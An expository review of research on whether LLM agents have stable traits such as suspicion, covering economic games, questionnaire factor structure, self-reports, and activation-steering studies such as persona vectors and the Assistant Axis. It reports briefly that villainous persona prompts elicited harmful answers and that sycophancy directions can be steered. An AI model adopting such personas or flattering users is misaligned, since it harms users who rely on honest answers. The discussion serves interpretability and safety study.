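Questionnaires have no payoffs, so answers to them might be unusually sensitive to wording. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on a choice about money in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so an A who cares only about money should offer nothing.

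Some prompts addressed the model directly as a player ("a pot must be divided between us"). Others described players A and B in the third person and told the model either to play A or to advise A. The table gives the estimated average offers when the prompt didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Advising A | Playing A, first person | Playing A, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
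| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Advising isn't quite the same task as playing, because an adviser may properly recommend the offer that earns the client most, whatever the adviser would do with their own money. But the two versions in which the model plays A have the same rules and payoffs, and the wording ("us" or "player A") still made a large difference for Maverick and both Mistral Small models.

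Cook and colleagues then fitted a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible offer. If x is the share that A offers, its value is

v(x) = (1 − x) − G × max(1 − 2x, 0) − E × max(2x − 1, 0)

The first term is the share A keeps. G is A's dislike of having more than B, and E is A's dislike of having less. When A offers less than half, each extra percentage point offered reduces A's share by one point and the gap between the shares by two. A should therefore offer half if G is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. The researchers added a random term to allow for other offers.

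Cook and colleagues estimated one set of values per model. G was about 1.5 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.17 for Maverick, compared with 0.42 in a review of experiments with people. They call the models' preferences consistent because the size of the pot didn't affect the offers and the random term was small. However, the function has no term for the prompt's wording. No single G can produce an average offer of 16% with one wording and 44% with another, so the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 depends on the mix of prompts in the data.

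G also may not measure a dislike of inequality. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but it doesn't affect A's payoff in this game. The model seems to have responded as if it were playing the ultimatum game, which can't be detected from a good fit to its offers.

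The models became more self-interested when the decision was presented as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources. Giving them personas had less effect. In a longer task about accepting or rejecting job offers, the researchers found that the models' choices were less consistent and their apparent preferences more fragile.

### A different task for the same trait

If suspicion is a trait, different measures of it should agree. Psychologists often test this with factor analysis, which assumes that

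answer = loading × trait + everything else

A statement's loading is how strongly people's ratings of it depend on the trait. Suppose a paranoia questionnaire contains the statements "people try to cheat me" and "strangers hide their motives", with standardized loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. If only the trait links people's ratings of the two, those ratings should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Researchers work backwards from such correlations to find how many traits there seem to be and which statements depend on each. This pattern is the questionnaire's factor structure.

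An LLM can get a typical human score without showing this pattern. If it answers 2 to every question in every run, its average of 2 may match a typical person's, but its answers have no variation for a trait to explain.

Peereboom and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis, which does not specify groupings in advance, on answers to a general personality questionnaire. The human answers mostly grouped by trait. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however, one factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions from different traits, where agreement lowers the trait score. This may be because runs differed mainly in how readily the model agreed with a statement, regardless of its content.

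The averages alone could have misled researchers. In people, honesty and humility correlated at −0.33 to −0.57 with dark traits such as sadism, as theory predicts. In GPT-4, the correlations were weaker but still negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher who checked only these might have concluded that both questionnaires worked. In GPT-3.5, they were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on dark traits.

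This is strong evidence against assuming that a human questionnaire measures the same thing in an LLM, but weaker evidence that LLMs lack stable traits. Runs of one LLM, like repeated answers from one person, may vary too little in a trait to reveal it. Peereboom and colleagues reply that the correlations between traits should still be in the right direction. But small changes in one person's answers needn't follow the pattern of differences between people.

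Models that are more consistent on one task also seem to be more consistent on another. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software problems, five times each, and measured how much the number of steps varied. The order from most to least consistent was again Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, with standard deviations of 18%, 30%, 47% and 69% of the average number of steps. The probability of four models matching an earlier order by chance is 1 in 24. However, the number of steps is a crude measure, because an agent can reach the same decision in different numbers of steps.

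A single overall score for a model's biases can be misleading. Researchers gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a one-sentence persona that described it as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. When the prompt named a well-known conformity experiment, the model usually went along with a group's wrong answers, and the persona stopped this. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model ignored the group even without the persona. The persona also reversed the model's response to gains and losses in a framing experiment. It made no difference to the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing project because of past spending, which the model never showed anyway.

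These effects did not change together, as they should have if the persona had simply made the model less suggestible. A single "susceptibility to bias" score would average them and describe none of them accurately. A replication profile would be more useful, because it records each effect's direction, size and the conditions under which it appears. The persona is weak evidence about traits, though, because telling a model that it is comfortable disagreeing is close to telling it not to conform.

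### Self-report against action

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents behave in line with what they report about themselves. They gave agents different backgrounds and asked each one to rate its agreement with a statement, such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi", from 1 to 5. They also used nine yes-or-no questions to measure how open each agent was to persuasion. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another LLM rated how much they agreed at the end, also from 1 to 5.

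For all seven small open-weight models, the self-reports predicted the direction of the results. Agents with similar preferences agreed more, and so did agents who had called themselves open to persuasion. But in the detailed analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, even pairs with opposite preferences averaged about 3.6 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Openness also usually didn't increase agreement between agents with opposite preferences, where it should have mattered most. Only 6 of 28 combinations of openness led these pairs to agree more than two stubborn agents did.

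Mooney and colleagues estimate that the most opposed pairs should have scored 1.8. This figure assumes that opponents disagree as strongly as allies agree. That may not be true of people either, since many soften a disagreement in conversation, and the study has no human conversations for comparison. The models also failed a test that assumes less, because pairs who both rejected a statement agreed less than pairs who both endorsed it, although their views matched equally well. Part of this gap could come from the judge, if it sometimes rated agreement with the statement instead of agreement between the agents.

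The self-reports in this study gave roughly the right order but the wrong levels. If the payment agent behaved the same way, its self-ratings might correctly show which of two prompts makes it more suspicious but poorly predict how often it checks under either one. A tester would need to observe some checks to convert the ratings into checking rates.

Mehta also compared self-reports with behaviour by asking three of the models after each run how confident they were in their answer. The ratings were almost useless for predicting errors, with ranking scores of 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between runs predicted errors better, with scores of 0.65 to 0.74. These results don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's evidence that capable LLMs act coherently on the probabilities they state, because a model can act in line with a belief that is wrong. For example, a payment agent that wrongly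 trusts a message may pay the invoice and report that it is confident.

### Can context explain the variation?

People's suspicion also varies with the situation. Someone may trust their colleagues but distrust callers who ask for a password, and we would still say that this person has some level of suspicion. Unstable estimates could therefore mean that an agent's parameter depends on context, in which case a tester should model this dependence instead of discarding the parameter.

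This reply works better for some changes than for others. An unknown sender is a reason to be more suspicious, and an adviser has a different job from a player, but reordering a questionnaire gives the agent no reason to become more or less suspicious. A context-dependent parameter can also be too flexible. If a tester estimates a separate p, the probability the agent assigns to a message being false, for every prompt, the model will fit all the prompts and predict nothing about the next one.

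A tester can test the reply by predicting behaviour in contexts not used in the fitting. Suppose the tester suspects that an unknown sender and urgent wording both raise p. The tester measures the payment agent's behaviour with neither feature and with each one separately, then predicts its behaviour with both. The table uses invented values, with a loss of 5 from paying on a false message, a checking cost of 1, β = 2 and no habit of checking (b = 0).

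| Message | p | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known sender, calm wording | 0.05 | 18% |
| Known sender, urgent wording | 0.10 | 27% |
| Unknown sender, calm wording | 0.15 | 38% |
| Unknown sender, urgent wording | Predicted: 0.27 | Predicted: 67% |

The 67% prediction assumes that the two features are separate pieces of evidence, so each multiplies the odds that the message is false. Urgency multiplies them by 2.1 and an unknown sender by 3.4. A model with one fixed p would predict the average rate so far, about 28%. A third model, which leaves out beliefs about fraud and adds up each feature's effect on the log odds of checking, would predict 50%. With 100 runs of the fourth message, the tester could usually tell these predictions apart. A rate near 67% would support a suspicion parameter that depends on context, while a rate near 50% would favour the third model.

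Even a correct prediction of this kind might reflect the messages more than the agent, because every agent may check more when an unknown sender writes urgently. To show that agents differ in suspicion, a tester should fit context effects that all the agents share and add one baseline for each agent. An agent's baseline functions as a trait if knowing it improves predictions in new contexts. Otherwise, the tester can describe the contexts and leave the trait out.

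Arbitrary changes of wording need different treatment because they may have no systematic effect to model. The tester can write many versions of the prompt and measure how much the results vary. If 30 versions give an average checking rate of 73%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between versions, the average is accurate to within about 4 points. But the rate for a new version could easily be anywhere from 53% to 93%, so the average is a poor guide to what the agent will do under any one prompt.

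Leaving out some runs of the same prompts when fitting the model tests only whether the agent repeats itself. Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test by leaving out whole subject areas and types of instruction, though they were predicting an LLM's belief about a particular case. For paranoia, a comparable test would fit the model to messages about invoices and then predict how the same agent handles a request for a password.

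## Do the parameters correspond to anything inside the model?

Suppose an estimate of the payment agent's suspicion holds across many prompts and predicts how the agent treats a request for a password. The estimate could still be a summary of the agent's choices, a feature of a character the model is playing, or a disposition, which is a stable tendency that has some basis in the network and exists even when nothing triggers it. Researchers can partly test which of these it is by reading and changing the model's internal activations.

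### A summary, a character or a disposition

People often predict a chess computer's next move by asking what it wants and what it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. He didn't consider such beliefs fictions, because the predictions rely on real patterns. A follower of Dennett could therefore accept that the payment agent has a threat prior of 0.15 solely because that assumption predicts its behaviour well.

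Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended the character view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). An LLM learns to continue texts by and about all sorts of people, and the context determines which character it plays. Words such as "believes" can then describe the character without implying that the model has human traits. On this view, the payment agent is suspicious in roughly the way a detective in a novel is.

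The disposition view requires something inside the model that makes the agent wary. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, argues that LLMs meet the main conditions for having internal representations, but finds the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, reports more narrowly that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents concepts such as fear internally and that these representations affect what it does. The paper adds that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

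The views lead to different expectations about an agent whose prompt called it a wary auditor.

| View | If someone removes the prompt | If the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | No prediction until someone estimates the parameter again | The estimate applies only to tasks like those behind it |
| Character | The model returns to its default character, unless the rest of the context suggests a wary one | The agent does what a wary auditor would do in the new task |
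| Disposition | Wariness from training stays, but wariness from the prompt may go | The same internal state goes with suspicion in both tasks and affects both |

If the prompt produced the wariness, removing the prompt is a weak test, because the wariness could disappear under all three views. An agent that training has made wary is a better test case, but defenders of the character view can reply that training changed the default character. The views also overlap. A model could play a wary character through an internal state that represents wariness, and that state could allow good predictions. The single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from 16 answers fits all three views, because they examined only answers.

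### Computing and testing a direction

To look for an internal basis, researchers usually compute a direction in the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study with Anthropic researchers among its authors. For a wary payment agent, the method would work as follows:

1. Write pairs of opposed system prompts, one asking for wariness and one for trust.
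2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Average the activations over the answers on each side.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

As a formula,

v = mean(h | wary prompt) − mean(h | trusting prompt)

Here h is the activation at one layer of the network, a list of thousands of numbers. Suppose it had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 3) for wary answers and (1, 3) for trusting ones. The direction v would be the difference, (3, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two kinds of answer.

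Researchers can read a new activation by projecting it onto v, which means measuring how far it extends in that direction. An activation of (2, 5) has a projection of 2, between the trusting average of 1 and the wary average of 4. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, as Liu and colleagues did with *CoBRA*. For example, they can add half of v, which turns (2, 5) into (3.5, 5), and test whether the agent then acts more warily.

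In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure for 240 traits and had an LLM score how strongly each answer showed the trait. They kept only traits with enough pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. Without such a filter, the average could include answers in which the model ignored the prompt.

According to Lu and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* found directions for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and a tendency to make things up. The paper used these directions to monitor and steer models, detect changes in character after fine-tuning, and counteract such changes during training. Looking for similar directions would be a useful check on Milano and Marocco's paranoid models, since the claim that their representations shifted rests on output probabilities.

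A direction may also capture incidental features of the prompts, such as a formal tone or the word "fraud". *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reduces this risk by computing directions on one set of situations and testing the steering on another.

### Why steering often fails

Steering works better for some traits than for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested the mean-difference method on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistants' behaviour and personality. It cites earlier findings that steering is often unreliable and can move behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

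One cause is disagreement between the examples. Each pair of prompts produces a difference in activations, and v is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means the same direction. If the pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so v represents neither pair well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between the differences predicts whether steering succeeds, while variation in their length matters much less.

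*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering success often depends more on the examples than on the model. A failed attempt to steer a payment agent might therefore reflect badly chosen examples rather than the lack of an internal basis for suspicion.

How closely the differences agree is also evidence about whether suspicion is one trait. A researcher could compute separate directions for suspicion of invoices, of requests for passwords and of being tested. Similar directions would make a shared threat prior more plausible, while nearly perpendicular ones would mean that the model probably handles the three kinds of suspicion separately. Averaging them into one direction would hide that separation.

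### The Assistant as a character

Lu and colleagues' main experiment provides the most detailed evidence for the character view. They studied three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). For each of 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, they collected 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. They then averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played the role, and computed the same average for its ordinary answers as an AI assistant.

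Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and evaluator. If the most extreme roles on each direction are placed at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first direction but well inside the range on the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles.

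Steering along this axis changed which character the models played. When a prompt called Qwen an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous persona. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time.

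The Assistant seems to build on characters that models learn before developers train them as assistants. Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of base models, which have only learned to continue text, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose.

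The models also moved along the axis during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. They stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or questioned them about their own awareness. The user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. This is weak support for the character view, because earlier conversation also shapes what the user writes next. Still, an agent's suspicion might similarly depend more on the latest message it received than on any lasting setting.

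To hold models near the Assistant end, the researchers used activation capping:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The projection is ⟨h, v⟩, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5, the program raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many, so the reduction could be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

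Capping is better evidence than ordinary steering that models use the axis, because it intervenes only when a model's own activations leave their usual range. But the axis is very broad, since angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant even though demons gave more harmful answers. The three models also didn't reason before answering, and none was a frontier model, so the results may not carry over to the models behind current agents.

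The axis complicates the search for a checking direction. In all three models, checking roles such as evaluator, examiner and reviewer were near the Assistant end. A direction computed from "check everything" prompts might therefore mostly represent the ordinary Assistant. Steering along it could make an agent more polite and less willing to play roles, as well as more careful. Researchers should compare the two directions before calling the checking direction verification bias.

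### Varying the strength of steering

In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the push in small steps, because a single successful push shows little about how an effect grows. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model far too weak to run an agent, and wrote 200 questions for each of four behaviours. One was satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. In one example, the satisficing answer to x² − 4 = 0 gives only x = 2, while the other answer also gives x = −2. Satisficing is the closest of the four to checking too little, but the main results concern reassurance, the tendency to comfort the user.

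Each question came with a reassuring answer labelled A and an unsupportive one labelled B. The researchers gave the model two copies of each text, one ending with the choice of A and the other with B, and averaged the differences in activations at the last token. They then added multiples of this average difference to the activations at one layer and measured how strongly later layers favoured A over B.

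The effect depended on the layer. Strengthening a push at the first layer raised the preference for A steeply when read at the next layer, but only slightly when read at the last. Strengthening a push at a later layer raised the preference smoothly, while pushes there in a random direction or perpendicular to the steering direction had almost no effect. The overall distribution of next words changed little, which suggests that the push didn't simply disrupt the model.

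Ismail and colleagues emphasise tipping points, where a small change in steering strength flips the model's preferred answer. In their example, the flip occurred at a strength of about zero, so the unsteered model must already have been close to a tie. A small push can flip a near tie even if the log odds change smoothly, so a tipping point in behaviour isn't evidence of a switch inside the model. Similarly, an agent that is almost indifferent between checking and paying may change its usual choice after a tiny increase in suspicion.

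A more serious problem is that the direction may partly represent the letter A, because the reassuring answer was always A. The random and perpendicular directions can't rule this out, since neither would favour a particular letter, but swapping the labels in half the questions would. The paper reports other limits, including that it measured only the next token and didn't identify which parts of the network produced the effect.

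### Giving credit to the right component

Some steering methods combine several operations, and the one with the impressive name may not be responsible for the effect. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this for a method based on conceptors. A conceptor is a matrix C that picks out the directions in which activations vary most when a model shows a trait. The method they tested changes an activation as follows:

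h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

m is the average activation when the model shows the trait, and I is the matrix that changes nothing. β is a multiplier here and has nothing to do with choice consistency. The term I − C shrinks the activation's distance from m in the directions the conceptor picks out, which sounds as if it should weaken the trait. But the method then multiplies the distance by β, which was 2. If the conceptor shrinks a distance to 0.9 of its size, the result is 1.8 times the original. In all 21 combinations of three models and seven traits, the smallest factor was about 1.66, so the method expanded every direction.

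The researchers then removed only C:

h′ = m + β(h − m)

With β = 2, this simpler operation pushes the activation directly away from the trait's average, so it could affect the trait without any conceptor. A comparison of the two versions used 480 pairs of answers, covering four traits in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Keeping the conceptor changed the average score by between −4.75 and 5.25 points, depending on the model and trait, and all twelve 95% confidence intervals included zero.

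The conceptor may still have an effect. Some intervals are wide enough to include meaningful effects, and 285 of the 480 pairs had different texts. Other settings make the conceptor change the activations much more, but the researchers didn't test how models behave with those settings. The scores also came from LLMs, and no person checked them. But the experiment does show why comparing a steered agent with an unsteered one isn't enough to identify which part of an intervention caused a change. If a complicated intervention makes the payment agent check more, a researcher who credits its "paranoia component" should remove only that component and see whether the extra checks disappear.

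### From possible cause to normal use

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model might produce that behaviour in some other way when nobody intervenes. Steering may also create activations that would never occur in ordinary use.

Sofroniew and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared results with and without steering. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

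The model then chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people. The more an activity activated the "hostile" direction, the less the model preferred it (a correlation of −0.74), while the "blissful" direction had the opposite relationship (0.71). Steering with the hostile direction while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's preference score by 303 points, and steering with the blissful direction raised it by 212. Across 35 emotions, directions that correlated more positively with preference also tended to raise it more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

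This agreement makes it more likely that the directions ordinarily influence the model's choices. However, the pushes were large, at half the average size of the model's activations, and an emotion direction might still be correlated with the real cause without being part of it. Blocking the direction's natural variation could test this.

Suppose the payment agent checks 18% of messages from known senders and 38% of similar messages from unknown ones, and a researcher has found a direction whose projection is higher for unknown senders. The researcher then gives the agent messages from unknown senders but holds the projection at its value for known ones. If the checking rate falls to 18%, the direction accounts for the sender's whole effect on checking. If it falls to 30%, the direction accounts for two fifths of the effect. If it stays at 38%, the agent relies on something else, even if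 steering along the direction works well. The researcher should also hold a few unrelated directions constant, in case any such interference reduces checking.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model may store the same information in several places. Razdan and Balamurugan removed one direction chosen to make a trait harder to detect, then trained a new classifier to detect it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 66%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, so that direction didn't contain all the information. They didn't generate any text with the models after the removal, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

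Even a direction that a model uses may not represent a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage. They also trained a classifier to detect what a character was feeling throughout a dialogue, including when the character didn't show it. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

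They suggest that a model may instead look up a character's emotional state in the earlier text when it needs it. An agent's suspicion could work the same way. The agent might be wary of a supplier for a hundred messages because it keeps rereading the record of an early fraud, without keeping any value for suspicion constantly active. A parameter p could then summarise the agent's behaviour well and have a basis in how the model processes the record, even if no single number inside the model corresponded to p throughout.

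### A direction for paranoia or checking

None of these studies isolates a direction for paranoia or verification bias and tests it on an agent's decisions to check. The seven traits that Razdan and Balamurugan took from *Persona Vectors* are sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. The emotion study comes closer, because its direction for "afraid" makes the word fragment "paran" more likely and some of its 171 emotion directions probably lie near suspicion. But a direction computed from stories represents the concept of an emotion, so it may also be active when the model reads about someone else's fear. A high projection also isn't a sign of paranoia when a message really is fraudulent.

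A researcher who found a candidate direction would also have to work out which parameter it changes. Decisions with nothing at stake would again help, because steering that raised p would not make the agent check more often in them, while steering that strengthened b, the habit of checking, would.

Steering could also help distinguish a high threat prior from a tendency to discount reassurance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on an argument that links steering directions to the log odds a model assigns to a concept. Suppose steering adds 1.2 to the log odds that a partner is hostile. This raises a probability of 5% to about 15%, just as a higher threat prior would. If each honest round then lowers the log odds by the usual amount, the steered and unsteered agents' log odds stay 1.2 apart. If steering instead makes the agent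 give honest rounds a fifth of their proper weight, the gap grows with each round, by about 0.55 in the earlier example, where an honest round halves the odds of hostility. A researcher could fit p after one, five and ten honest rounds to see which pattern appears.

### What chatbots say about themselves

Asking a model whether it is suspicious is much easier than studying its activations. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi et al., 2025) took a similar approach, treating ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The models answered open questions about their history, relationships and fears, then completed psychiatric questionnaires designed for people. Grok and especially Gemini described their training as a painful childhood with strict parents and punishment, which had left them vigilant and afraid of making mistakes. All three models' scores would suggest psychiatric problems by the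 usual human cut-offs.

These accounts are weak evidence of an internal state. The therapist's questions presuppose a client with a painful past, and the models' training data includes many accounts of therapy, as well as descriptions of how developers reward and penalise models in training. A model can combine the two into a coherent story about punishment, as the role-play view predicts, without remembering its training or having an internal state that makes it more vigilant in other tasks.

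The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. ChatGPT and Grok scored higher when the questions came one at a time in the style of therapy. When they received a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognised it and gave answers that suggested few symptoms. Scores that reflected a lasting condition inside the model shouldn't vary so much with the format, although a model that recognises the test might also give answers that mask such a condition.

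Lu and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. Messages demanding an account of inner experience were among those that moved models away from their default character. When steered, the models also gave false accounts of their past. Qwen, for example, claimed to come from São Paulo. A therapy session that presses a model to describe its fears may therefore bring out a different character from the one that appears when the model handles invoices.

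Self-reports can still carry some information. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuned models described their learned behaviour without examples of it in the prompt, and others in which models predicted their own responses better than other models could. In both cases, researchers could compare the report with what the model did. If a chatbot says that punishment has made it vigilant, researchers could test whether it makes more checks than the evidence warrants, and whether it also does so in a new context without a therapist.
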